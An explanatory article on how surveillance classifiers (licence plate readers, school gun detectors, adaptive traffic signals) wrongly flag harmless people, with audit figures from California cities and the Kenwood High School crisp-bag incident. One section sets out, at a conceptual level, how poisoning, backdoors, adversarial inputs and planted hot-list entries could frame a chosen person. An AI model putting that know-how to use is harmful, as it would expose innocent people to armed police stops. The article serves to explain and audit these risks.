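# How manipulated or drifting classifiers can make traffic and surveillance systems mistake harmless people for threats

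## How an automated monitoring system comes to call someone a threat

Police forces, schools and road authorities now use software for much of the initial review of their camera and sensor data. Most of these systems rely on a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to assign an input, such as an image, to one of several categories, such as "gun" or "no gun". Some categories trigger a response, such as an officer stopping a car, a school calling the police or a traffic light staying red for longer. Classifiers sometimes put harmless people or ordinary traffic in a category meant for threats and incidents. Many of these mistakes are accidents, but a person with the right access can also cause them deliberately by changing the examples the classifier learns from, the list of wanted cars, the scene in front of the camera or the program itself. The officer who receives the alert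 usually cannot tell an accidental mistake from a deliberate one.

### Three systems in use

An automated licence plate reader is a camera, mounted on a pole, bridge or patrol car, with software that reads the number plates in its pictures. The system checks each number against one or more hot lists of plates that police want to find, and alerts an officer if there is a match. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024) cites a 2020 survey in which every American police department serving more than a million residents used these readers. The FBI supplies a national hot list and sends out updates twice a day.

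Camera-based weapon detection runs on footage from ordinary security cameras and can find only weapons in plain view. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that four of the state's 24 school systems used it. One of them, Baltimore County, runs a product from the Virginia company Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*.

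Adaptive traffic signals work in a similar way to systems that look for criminals, but they look for queues. Sensors collect data, software works out better timing for the lights, the signals adopt it, and the process repeats every few minutes, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Adaptive Signal Control Technology*. The sensors may be wire loops under the road surface, cameras, radar or magnetic detectors, according to Motor1's *Do Traffic Lights Actually Know When You're Coming?*. Israel's national road company has installed about 170 signals with cameras that identify vehicles and measure queues up to 100 metres from the junction, Globes reports in *The solution for Israel's jammed roads*. Road authorities can use similar data to detect crashes. *DARTS* (2025), a paper on detecting incidents by drone, reports that earlier programs for analysing roadside video had an average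 accuracy of about 90%, and it treats verification as essential for sending out emergency crews.

### One sighting, step by step

A student walks past a school camera at dusk carrying a dark umbrella. The camera sends frames to an object detector, a classifier that also marks where each object is in the image. Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes software that finds a human body, searches for a firearm close to it, and then follows both across successive frames to judge whether someone is brandishing a gun. Tying the object to a body and to several frames in a row should prevent some easy mistakes, such as flagging a gun-shaped shadow on a wall, but the system may still mistake the umbrella for a gun.

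*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as a function h: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y is the set of labels. Each input is a list of numbers (x₁, …, xₙ) that describe its features. For a picture, these can be the brightness of each pixel. Every possible picture is then a point in a space with many dimensions, and training divides that space into regions, one for each label. The line between regions is called the decision boundary. It may not run where a person would draw it, especially in parts of the space with few training examples, which may well include pictures of umbrellas at dusk.

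The program usually scores how strongly a picture resembles a gun, and the system raises an alert only if the score is above a threshold. Lungu and Johnson, two researchers at the University of Virginia, compare the threshold to a control knob. Lowering it catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms, which are alerts about a harmless person, vehicle or event. Raising it does the reverse. They add that vendors or agencies tend to choose the setting quietly, although it helps determine when police act.

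If the umbrella scores high enough, a person checks the image. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring staff review it before it goes to the school system (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Trained staff in the district's safety department then validate or cancel the alert. Under Baltimore County Public Schools' procedure, they notify the police only if they have validated it. The Maryland Center for School Safety considers such a check necessary for every alert because none of the systems it looked at can identify a weapon with 100% accuracy.

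A plate reader's classifier only reads the characters, which the system then looks up in a database. According to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, the officer's screen shows the photograph beside the software's reading, so the officer can notice if it mistook an 8 for a B. Under Virginia State Police policy (2025), an alert does not amount to reasonable suspicion, the legal minimum for a stop, and the officer must either find independent grounds or confirm that the vehicle matches the database entry. This comparison is good at catching misread plates but much worse at catching wrong entries, because the officer is checking the car against the incorrect record.

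Adaptive signals have the fewest steps between detection and action. They collect and analyze data automatically, so a false count can lead to a badly timed light within minutes, with nobody to cancel it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* lists the ability to react to accidents and special events as an advantage, but the signals can react just as quickly to a falsely detected accident.

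### Why most alerts about rare threats are false

How many alerts are right depends heavily on how rare the threat is. The base rate is the share of all sightings that really are threats. The detection rate is the share of real threats for which the system raises an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless sightings for which it does so. Out of N sightings, the system can expect to produce N × base rate × detection rate true alerts and N × (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate false ones. Precision is the share of alerts that are right. To get it, one divides the true alerts by all alerts, and N cancels out:

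precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a camera network makes 1,000,000 sightings a day and 2 of them show real weapons. The detector finds 90% of real weapons and raises a false alarm on only 0.01% of harmless sightings. On an average day, it gives 1.8 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 1.8 / 101.8, or under 2%. A million sightings a day is plausible, since it comes to about 143 per camera across 7,000 cameras.

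Detecting more of the real weapons would barely improve precision, which would still be just under 2% with a perfect detection rate. To make half the alerts right, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate more than fiftyfold, to about 0.00018%. For the same reason, a high score on a single alert means less than it seems to. In a lawsuit over an armed police response to a bag of crisps at a Baltimore County school, the plaintiffs allege that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%, as Matthews reports. Such a score reflects the base rate only if someone has calibrated it on footage in which weapons are as rare as they are in real school corridors.

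Human review can greatly increase the share of alerts that are correct. If reviewers in the invented example threw out 96 of the 100 false alerts and kept all the true ones, about 31% of the remaining alerts would be correct. The 96 comes from a finding by Maryland's inspector general for education that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software had flagged. Even so, fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the Baltimore County schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. Matthews cautions against reading this as a 99% error rate, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security* reports that ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, said it had sent clients about 4,000 alerts in 2026 and that more than 160 had led to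 police apprehensions. That is roughly 4%, though police may apprehend someone who has no gun or fail to apprehend someone who has one.

Large scan volumes can also make the risk look greater than it is. Flock, a large maker of plate readers, claims 99% accuracy. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, applies the implied 1% error rate to 20 billion scans a month and gets 200 million mistakes. But a misread plate leads to a false alert only if the wrong number is on a hot list, so the number of drivers at risk of a stop must be far smaller. Audits of actual alerts are a better guide to that number.

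The low precision makes tampering harder to notice. If someone caused ten extra false alerts a day in the invented example, all about the same person, the daily total would rise from about 102 to 112 and precision would fall from 1.8% to 1.6%. This would do that person serious harm, but staff who already dismiss a hundred false alerts a day could easily miss it.

### How a harmless person ends up on the wrong side

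An alert depends on the input, the trained model, the threshold and, for plate readers, the list of plates to flag. Somebody can change any of these. The US standards agency NIST (2025) has published a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, sorted partly by the access an attacker needs. It covers most of the methods described below.

An attacker can change an image or a scene so that an unchanged model misclassifies it. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. The attacker has to control what the deployed model receives, and being able to submit test images and see the model's outputs, which NIST calls query access, helps a great deal. Suciu and colleagues point out that such attacks do not work on a target the attacker cannot modify. This is a drawback for framing someone else, because making a stranger look armed would require changing what the stranger wears or carries, what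 is nearby, or the video feed.

Poisoning the training data shifts a classifier's decision boundary without changing the input it will misclassify. Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a virus scanner to flag someone else's harmless program. Without altering the program, she adds her own samples to the scanner's training set, shifting the boundary until the scanner classifies the program as malicious. She doesn't need to control the labels, and she tries to leave the scanner's other decisions unchanged because a drop in overall performance would raise suspicion. In principle, the same attack could make a surveillance system flag a harmless pedestrian. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion* lists a cruder variant in which the attacker flips the labels on training examples.

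Poisoning requires influence over some of the training data, but the attacker may not always have to be an insider. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), assumes that operators keep training a model on data from its daily use, and Omnilert says that dismissed alerts help improve its system. Anyone who walks past the camera contributes to such data. Whether an outsider could exploit this depends on who vets the pictures before they are used for training.

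A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A detector with a backdoor might work normally for months, then report a gun whenever a particular logo comes into view. To plant a backdoor by poisoning data, an attacker has to tamper with the training data and later add the trigger to the detector's input. According to NIST, no other attack in the literature requires both. But if the trigger is something the victim already wears, the attacker can skip the second step. A supplier or contractor with access to the source code or the model's parameters can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data.

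**Changing the list or the definition** of a threat takes no knowledge of machine learning. The police software that the Office of Justice Programs describes typically lets an officer add plates by hand. Only law enforcement and criminal justice agencies can enter records in the FBI's files of stolen plates and vehicles, so the attacker would have to be an insider, have an insider's password, or deceive the police with a false report. An administrator could similarly make a weapon detector flag more harmless objects by lowering its alert threshold.

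In 2026, what was apparently a small accidental error in a plate record led police to stop the wrong driver. One manufacturer's plate from New Jersey had gone missing, and somewhere between the report and Flock's system the entry apparently widened to cover other plates with the same first and last characters. Police in Nebraska then stopped the motoring journalist Tim Esterdahl in a Range Rover with a different plate, and the mistake took about 90 minutes to sort out, according to TheBlaze's *Welcome to the new traffic stop, where it's your word against AI's* (2026). Esterdahl did not blame the officer, who had acted properly on a bad alert and would have seen the same thing if someone had altered the entry deliberately.

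### Who would want a false alarm

Most people who attack a security system want it to miss something. Fewer want to set it off, but there are at least three plausible reasons to do so.

One motive for manipulating a classifier is to harass a particular person. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026), from the Institute for Justice, an American civil liberties law firm, catalogues more than 100 incidents of plate reader abuse, including romantic stalking and wrongful stops. An officer who stalks a former partner through the system already has a motive and a login, and may need nothing else to add a plate to a list. Poisoning a model would take the officer much more work for the same result. It makes more sense for an attacker who can reach the training data but not the list.

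Another reason to cause false alarms is to tie up the police or the people who review alerts. NIST classes attacks meant to deny others timely use of a system as availability breakdowns. Such an attack needs many alerts, and it hardly matters whom they are about. In the invented example, an attacker who doubled the false alarm rate to 0.02% would give reviewers about 200 alerts a day instead of 100, while the detector's accuracy across all sightings would fall from 99.99% to 99.98%. False reports of queues or crashes could also waste road crews' time.

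The last is to discredit the system, so that its owner switches it off or its users stop paying attention. Suciu and colleagues treat errors beyond the intended target as a drawback for the attacker, because they reduce trust in the classifier. But those errors might be the goal for a rival vendor, a determined opponent of surveillance, or a burglar who wants the next alert ignored. Attacks that cause widespread errors should be easier to notice than one aimed at a single person, though noticing them doesn't reveal the cause.

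### When the world changes instead

A system can also go wrong without an attacker. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to the right answer, that makes a model less accurate. Here, p(x) is how often each kind of input x occurs, p(y|x) is how likely each answer y is to be right given that input, and either can change without the other.

Input drift is a change in p(x), the distribution of the inputs. *Towards Intelligent Traffic Signaling in Dhaka City Based on Vehicle Detection* (2025) reports on camera-driven signals tested on real roads. Signal timing depended on how accurately the software detected vehicles, which in turn depended on the camera images. The paper concludes that the cameras needed better positions and shielding against sunlight and bad weather. Low sun can change the image of a lorry, perhaps into one unlike anything in the training data, even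 though the lorry itself is the same.

When p(y|x) changes, an answer that was right yesterday can be wrong today for the same input. This happens all the time with license plates, because owners recover stolen cars and renew lapsed insurance. The Providence Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers* warns officers that agencies may update their hot lists more often than the department uploads them. Jalopnik's *Cops Ticket Insured Driver For Having No Insurance Because Flock Said So* describes a student in Georgia whom police stopped on two consecutive days over the insurance on her new car, although she had a valid card with her. The article attributes the stops to insurance records that lag behind the real-time plate reader, a problem that better cameras would not have fixed.

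Category drift is a change in what a category such as "threat" covers, either in the model or in the rules its operators apply. Plate readers were first used to find particular cars, mostly stolen ones. An American Civil Liberties Union report of October 2026 describes police using them with AI to pick out drivers whose travel history looks "suspicious", even when the car is on no list and no offence is known, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns*. The category now includes these drivers even though their behaviour hasn't changed. The category could also widen in weapon detection. ZeroEyes (2026), which became known for detecting guns, now advertises knife detection as well, and the Maryland law that ordered the study of school systems doesn't define "deadly weapon".

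Tampering can look like any of these. A poisoned model can behave like one that has gradually come to classify more people as threats, and a plate planted on the watchlist looks like an outdated entry. Operators who watch for drift often keep a reference set, a fixed and protected collection of labelled examples on which they repeatedly test the model. These tests can reveal that the model's answers have changed if the set includes the kind of case affected. They cannot reveal a planted plate, because the watchlist is not part of the model, and they do not prevent the operators themselves from deciding to count more people as threats.

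## How often audits find harmless people flagged

Three cities in California have published figures on their plate reader alerts, but the figures measure different things. Police in Roseville checked whether the software had read the plates correctly. The Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general looked at what officers recorded after each alert. Police in Oakland counted their alerts but not how many were wrong.

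### Misread plates in Roseville

Roseville began using Flock's cameras in 2021. In 2023 and 2024, the cameras sent police 1,427 alerts for vehicles listed as stolen or linked to a felony. The Roseville Police Department found that the software had misread the license plate in 1,011 of them (71%) and matched it correctly in the other 416. The department says none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

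These are counts of alerts, and one car can set off many, so the number of drivers affected is probably well below 1,011. One man's car came up at least six times because the software read a 9 on his plate as an 8, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026). The alerts continued after he agreed to remove a plate cover that officials thought might be causing the problem. The cameras also missed cars that officers were looking for, including some connected with mailbox burglaries and a break-in at a deli, so the false alarms were not simply a tradeoff for catching every wanted car.

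Flock blames the way Roseville set up its cameras. The city photographs only the backs of vehicles, to avoid capturing drivers' faces, and it used older hardware mounted higher and further from traffic than the company recommends. This setup could well explain a good part of the problem, since distant plates are harder to read. A similar count from a city with a standard installation would show how much.

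Flock also says that Roseville's cameras have improved significantly since then. The police dispute this, according to the Business Insider investigation quoted in Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026). Davis Vanguard reports only that the department says its data for 2025 and 2026 are too incomplete to tell. In April 2025 a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong. That one week may have been unusually bad, but it came after the period in which Flock admits there were problems.

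Roseville seems to have avoided wrongful stops because its staff check each alert several times. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the hot list entry and can usually catch a misread character, such as a 9 read as an 8, before anyone goes looking for the car. The dispatcher then asks the agency that listed the plate whether it is still wanted. An officer who finds the car must also read the plate by eye and repeat the number to the dispatcher. However, the figure of zero wrongful stops comes from the department itself, and Davis Vanguard reports only that the department is not aware of any.

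### How accurate cameras can give mostly wrong alerts

Flock's accuracy figures are far higher than 29%, but they measure something different. The company says its cameras read more than 96% of plate *characters* correctly in optimal conditions. It has also claimed to capture 93% of *plates* accurately, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), and Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town* reports that its claims have ranged from 93% to 99% over time.

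A camera that reads most characters correctly can still misread many plates. A standard California plate has seven characters. If a camera read each one correctly 96% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would read the whole plate correctly only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75). In practice, mistakes tend to cluster on dirty or badly lit plates, so the share of plates read correctly would probably be higher.

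But even 93% accuracy per plate can produce results like Roseville's, because so few passing cars are wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city's cameras read 10 million plates and that 100 of them belong to cars the police want. At 93% accuracy, the cameras produce 93 correct alerts. They also misread about 700,000 plates on ordinary cars. Nearly all of these misreadings match nothing on the hot list, but if one in 3,000 does, they produce about 233 false alerts. About 71% of all the alerts are then wrong.

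| Share of plates read correctly | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 93 | 233 | 71% |
| 97% | 97 | 100 | 51% |
| 99% | 99 | 33 | 25% |

I chose the one in 3,000 to reproduce Roseville's result, so the example doesn't tell us how accurate its cameras were.

The length of the hot list also matters. If the police made it ten times longer by adding cars stolen in distant states, a misread plate would be about ten times as likely to match an entry, but the number of wanted cars driving past would hardly change.

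### Out-of-date records in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, the software often read the plate correctly but the list was wrong. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the police department's cameras made 210,568,103 reads. Flock and Motorola supplied the cameras on poles, Motorola also supplied roof cameras for about 140 patrol cars, and Axon's plate-reading software ran on video cameras inside about 1,500 patrol cars.

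Officers could record what they did about an alert only in Axon's application, so the inspector general had outcomes only for the in-car cameras. Dividing the errors by 210 million reads would therefore give a meaninglessly low error rate. The Axon cameras produced just over 50,000 alerts about 5,911 different plates. Many of the alerts were repeats, because several patrol cars at the same scene can each scan the same plate.

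| What the inspector general found | Number |
|---|---|
| Match confirmed, no action recorded | 4,575 |
| Match confirmed, but the recorded action was inaccurate | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Match confirmed, but the vehicle was not stolen | 161 |
| Stolen plates found on vehicles not reported stolen | 24 |

These numbers add up to more than 5,911, so some incidents must appear more than once. The application also recorded "no action taken" whenever an officer chose nothing from the menu. The inspector general warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

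The 161 alerts are the clearest evidence of harmless people being flagged. Officers confirmed that the plate matched the list, but later investigation showed that the car was not stolen. Roseville's police would apparently have counted such alerts as correct matches, since they checked only whether the software had read the plate properly. Some of Roseville's 416 correct matches may therefore have involved harmless drivers too.

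The true number in Los Angeles may also be higher than 161, because an officer who takes no action on an alert is unlikely to discover that the record is out of date. If the records behind the 4,575 alerts with no action were wrong as often as those behind the recoveries and the 161 combined, there would be well over a thousand more. This is only an illustration, because officers may have ignored the alerts that looked least promising, and the error rate among those could be different.

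#### Were all 161 drivers stopped?

Accounts differ on whether all 161 alerts led to traffic stops. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that police pulled over all 161, and CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras* also describes them as traffic stops. The office of Los Angeles Council District 13 refers only to at least 161 alerts, which it says "can lead to" dangerous encounters. The inspector general's wording supports the council office, since he describes alerts and subsequent investigations but doesn't say that every investigation involved a stop. His staff checked body-camera recordings for stops that ended in an arrest, but he describes no such check for the 161 alerts.

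Drivers whom officers did stop may have been frightened. An alert doesn't immediately show why a plate is on the list, and officers often treat the stop as high-risk. They call for backup and a helicopter and order people out of the car, usually with weapons drawn. Officers used these tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests. There is no equivalent figure for drivers of cars that were not stolen.

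Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* quotes an error rate of 32.3%, which Futurism calculated by dividing 161 by the sum of 161 and the 337 stolen cars recovered. This leaves out the thousands of alerts on which officers recorded no action, so it is not the chance that an alert is wrong. It also doesn't measure how well the cameras read plates, because they read all 161 plates correctly.

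The LAPD alerts with known outcomes came from Axon's in-car cameras, not from Flock's cameras on poles, although Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* links the errors to Flock's hot list feature. The police did stop using Flock in July 2026, but the department's chief information officer said the unresolved issue was who owned the data and what happened to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD suspends use of Flock surveillance cameras over privacy issues* (2026). The contract with Axon continued.

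#### Why a recovered car stays on the list

The Los Angeles cameras check plates against three databases, which have different rules for removing entries. An entry in the California Department of Justice's database stays until the agency that made it removes it. Entries by the county sheriff's department also don't expire automatically. Entries that the Los Angeles police add to their own list by hand expire after three days. A stolen car can therefore keep setting off alerts after its owner gets it back if an employee at another agency forgets to remove the entry.

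The police department gave much the same explanation in its response to the audit, quoted by 404 Media. It said that the errors generally come from the timing of record updates, such as when another jurisdiction or a vehicle owner is slow to clear a plate. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has similarly blamed the FBI's national database, which he called a static file with no feedback mechanism, according to Slashdot. He said that Flock had tried to work around it with a function called "suppression". Langley has an interest in blaming another organization's database, but better cameras wouldn't have prevented the 161 errors in Los Angeles.

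A phone call might have caught the error. Roseville's dispatchers ask the agency that listed a plate whether it is still looking for the car, which catches an out-of-date entry if that agency has the right information. Los Angeles policy requires officers only to try to verify a record before an investigative stop.

### Oakland's 1.1 million alerts

Oakland recorded far more alerts than Los Angeles, but there is much less information about them. The police department's annual report, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), gives 638,747,333 plate reads and 1,099,837 alerts for 2025. That is about 3,000 alerts a day, or one for every 581 reads. Of these alerts, 657,345 came from official hot lists, 330,905 from lists made by other agencies, and 111,587 from the department's own lists.

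Most of the alerts from official lists were for stolen plates (620,331), and another 33,235 were for stolen vehicles. The police left notifications for both types switched off because they did not have the staff to respond to so many. These two types made up about 59% of all alerts. The remaining alerts could still send officers out to look for a car, sometimes with a helicopter.

The police give no count of wrong alerts. They list 425 "success stories", including 162 arrests, but many of these may have come from searches of old sightings rather than alerts, and the department can't calculate an error rate from successes alone. Its April 2026 policy requires officers to record every stop that follows an alert, with its outcome. If officers comply, Oakland could eventually publish how many drivers police stopped because of a wrong alert, a figure missing from all three cities.

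### When there is no right answer to check

An auditor can compare a plate with its photograph or ask an owner whether a car is still missing, but it is harder to check whether someone's driving is "suspicious". Tom's Hardware reported that, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, police have used AI to pick out drivers by their travel history. The software may be right about where a car has been, but whether those journeys are suspicious depends on how the police or the vendor defined "suspicious".

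How often officers find drugs or other evidence after such stops isn't enough to judge the software. A search can find nothing even when the software applied its definition correctly, and some searches would succeed even if the definition were useless, since police who searched enough cars at random would also find something. A fairer test would compare the drivers the software flagged with similar drivers it didn't flag. This would require reliable records of every stop, which Los Angeles did not have even for stolen cars.

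An auditor could check part of the process by looking through the photographs for misread plates, which add journeys to a car's history that it never made. In Los Angeles, the inspector general writes that the plate reader system does not identify patterns and that police do not use its data for predictive policing, so his figures do not cover people flagged for their travel patterns. But the department's policy allows police to use plate data for "situational awareness operations", a phrase so broad that it is hard to say when a search was unjustified.

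Weapon detection is somewhere in between. A reviewer can see from the image that a supposed gun is an umbrella, but must judge whether a realistic replica justified the alert.

### Mistakes that someone may have made on purpose

None of these counts separates accidents from sabotage. If a police employee falsely listed a former partner's car as stolen, another officer would receive the alert, confirm the plate, investigate, and select "not stolen" from the menu. The case would look just like the 161 in Los Angeles. Slow updates may well explain nearly all of those, but the inspector general does not trace each entry to the person who made it.

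The routine checks in Los Angeles and Oakland focus on searches. Los Angeles staff inspect search terms every month to ensure compliance with policy, not to identify misconduct. Oakland's police examined 496 search records and found a report or incident number in 98% of them, but this did not test whether the entries on its hot lists were made honestly. Every 60 days, Roseville's internal affairs unit reviews plates added by hand, so it would have a better chance of finding a planted one.

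The inspector general counted one kind of possible deception, the 24 stolen plates on vehicles not reported stolen. He notes that thieves put plates from inconspicuous cars on stolen ones to avoid capture, which means they are trying to avoid an alert rather than cause one.

Tampering with the software itself would be harder to find in such figures. A targeted attack might cause repeated alerts about one person, like those about the Roseville driver whose plate had a 9 that the software kept misreading as an 8. There is no sign of tampering in that case, and 8 and 9 are easy to confuse. To rule it out, someone would have to run the same photographs through a copy of the software known to be sound, and the police would probably need Flock's help to do that.

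## How single false alarms led to a police response

The best-documented example of one false alarm ending with police pointing guns at a teenager is the alert over a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. The school district published a timeline, the state's Inspector General for Education investigated, and four students sued in November 2026.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

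Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos that his coach had given him. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarizes the students' complaint, which alleges that Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and approved it.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends out the alert |
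| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The 7:21 entry comes from the complaint, and the other times come from Baltimore County Public Schools. The human check worked within about two minutes, but the principal still started a police response 11 minutes later.

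She could do so because the alert had gone to many more people than the three who decided on it. The Baltimore Banner, reporting on the Inspector General's findings, says 15 people received it, five from the school system and ten from the county police. According to the district, other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes", but anyone who knows about an alert can still call the police. Cancelling the alert in Omnilert's system ended the response there but had no effect on the principal's call to an officer.

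In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says the principal "overrode" the cancellation, but the Inspector General's account differs. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. Investigators found that a user who zoomed in this way on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. The principal told them she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to police, who by then had cleared the grounds. This is her own account, but it is consistent with the complaint, which says only that she did not acknowledge the notice.

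The warning seems to have become more definite before it reached the officers, if UA.News' summary of an Ars Technica article is accurate. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips* reports that the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. By the time the first officer arrived, police were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

At least six police cars came. According to the complaint, officers ordered all four teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them, though CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police searched only one. Officers found the crisp bag in a bin about three minutes after detaining the students, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*. The complaint also alleges that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before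 they drew their guns. The sergeant had already seen from the same alert that the object was a bag of crisps.

The district told investigators that it had trained administrators and principals in person before it switched Omnilert on. The Inspector General could not confirm this because the district provided no attendance logs. Investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and had given no individual training. They recommended that the district hold training twice a year, review how many people receive alerts, and use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025.

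### How rare was a mistake like this?

The Inspector General counted 9,500 cameras in the system, more than the "over 7,000" the district had reported a month earlier. They had produced thousands of alerts since 2023. The students' lawyer puts the number of false positives at 12 a day. At that rate, each camera would produce about one every two years, but the safety staff in the central office would have to review all 12 each day and judge every one correctly.

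Fewer than 1% of the alerts required a call to the police. News reports on the lawsuit have treated the rest as false positives, a reading Matthews cautioned against. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that the Inspector General found that 99% of alerts were false positives, and WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* includes a similar statement.

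The Kenwood incident was much rarer than a false positive because it also required a recipient to act on a cancelled alert. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* links to a report that another false Omnilert alert led staff to move students at Parkville High School, in the same county, the following month.

### Why the software flagged the picture

The Inspector General and Omnilert explain the original mistake differently. The Inspector General's report attributes it to the position and angle of Allen's hand. He was holding an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket, and the report states that the software did not detect a crisp bag as a threat. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. Allen disagreed when police showed him the picture. He remembers holding the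 bag with "two hands and one finger out", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI flagged Doritos bag as gun, police handcuff four Maryland teens*.

Both explanations could be true. Omnilert's software looks for a firearm close to a human body, so the shiny object and the hand that seemed to grip it might each have raised the score. The company could test this by editing the original frame, first dulling the reflection and then changing the hand, and checking when the score drops below the threshold. No such test appears in the published accounts. Without one, it is hard to know whether better lighting would prevent another mistake or whether students would have to change how they hold snacks.

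### Did race play a part?

The Inspector General's office had received complaints that the software flagged students of colour and disadvantaged students more often than others. The office concluded in its report that Omnilert "did not show any bias", reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender and focuses only on a moving object. All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. He told WMAR-2 News that he would expect the system to flag a Black person walking a dog on school grounds but not a white woman doing the same.

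The Inspector General's reasoning doesn't rule out what Davis suspects. A classifier that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example because its training pictures included fewer people with dark skin. Comparing false alarm rates for students of different races holding similar objects in similar light would test this, but Davis has no such comparison to support his view either.

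He also asks whether the principal would have contacted an officer if the teenagers had been white. A finding about the software cannot show whether she would have. Her decision contributed more to the police response than the software's mistake did, because safety staff had already corrected that mistake.

The students are suing Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal, the district's head of school safety and police officers for unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence, among other claims. They want damages and an order barring the school system from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the allegations. Omnilert has apologized for what the students went through and says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", implying that the failure came after its own part in the process. But according to the complaint, Omnilert's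 monitoring staff had also approved the image.

### A clarinet, a number plate and a joke

In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown because ZeroEyes' software had mistaken a student's clarinet for a gun. ZeroEyes sends each suspected weapon to analysts at its own monitoring centre, who are supposed to confirm it before anyone alerts the school or the police. That check apparently failed, as Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. At Kenwood, the vendor's reviewers seem to have made the same kind of mistake, but district staff caught it. Oviedo may have had no equivalent second check before the lockdown. Afterwards the principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. That would have made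 the image harder for the analysts to judge.

A missing New Jersey plate led police to stop the wrong Range Rover, a mistake that began before any camera was involved. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes a writer whom police stopped, who explains that the missing plate was 34 03 DTM and his was 34 10 DTM. Flock's system listed the missing plate as 34 DTM, without the small number in the middle. The cameras did not register the small number on his plate either, so the two matched. An officer told him that police were tracking four other cars with the same plate pattern in Minnesota that week.

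Flock says its software worked correctly. A company representative told the writer that the software would have raised the alert even if the middle number had been full size, because police want alerts on partial plates, which are sometimes all a witness remembers. Flock trains officers to compare the whole plate with the entry before they act, so the officer is the only safeguard against a match the software is designed to make. Roseville's practice of calling the agency that listed the plate might not have helped unless the dispatcher had asked for the full number, since the agency would truthfully have said that it was still looking for 34 DTM.

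Software that scans students' messages can lead to an arrest even when it gets the words right. Fortune (2025) describes a teenage girl whom police arrested over a violent joke she wrote after friends teased her about her tan. Her mother called the comment wrong and stupid but said the context showed it was no threat. The software had the girl's exact words without the conversation around them, and a reviewer who sees only the flagged sentence lacks that context too.

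Reviewers at VOLT, another company that scans school cameras, get more context because they watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment. But VOLT's chief executive told Education Week (2025) that the aim is a "quick, split-second decision", and a few seconds may not be enough to show where an object came from. Omnilert lets schools monitor the alerts themselves instead of using its reviewers. Local staff may recognize a clarinet player from the school band, but a school that does this gives up one of the two checks that Baltimore County had.

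### Experiments on people who check alerts

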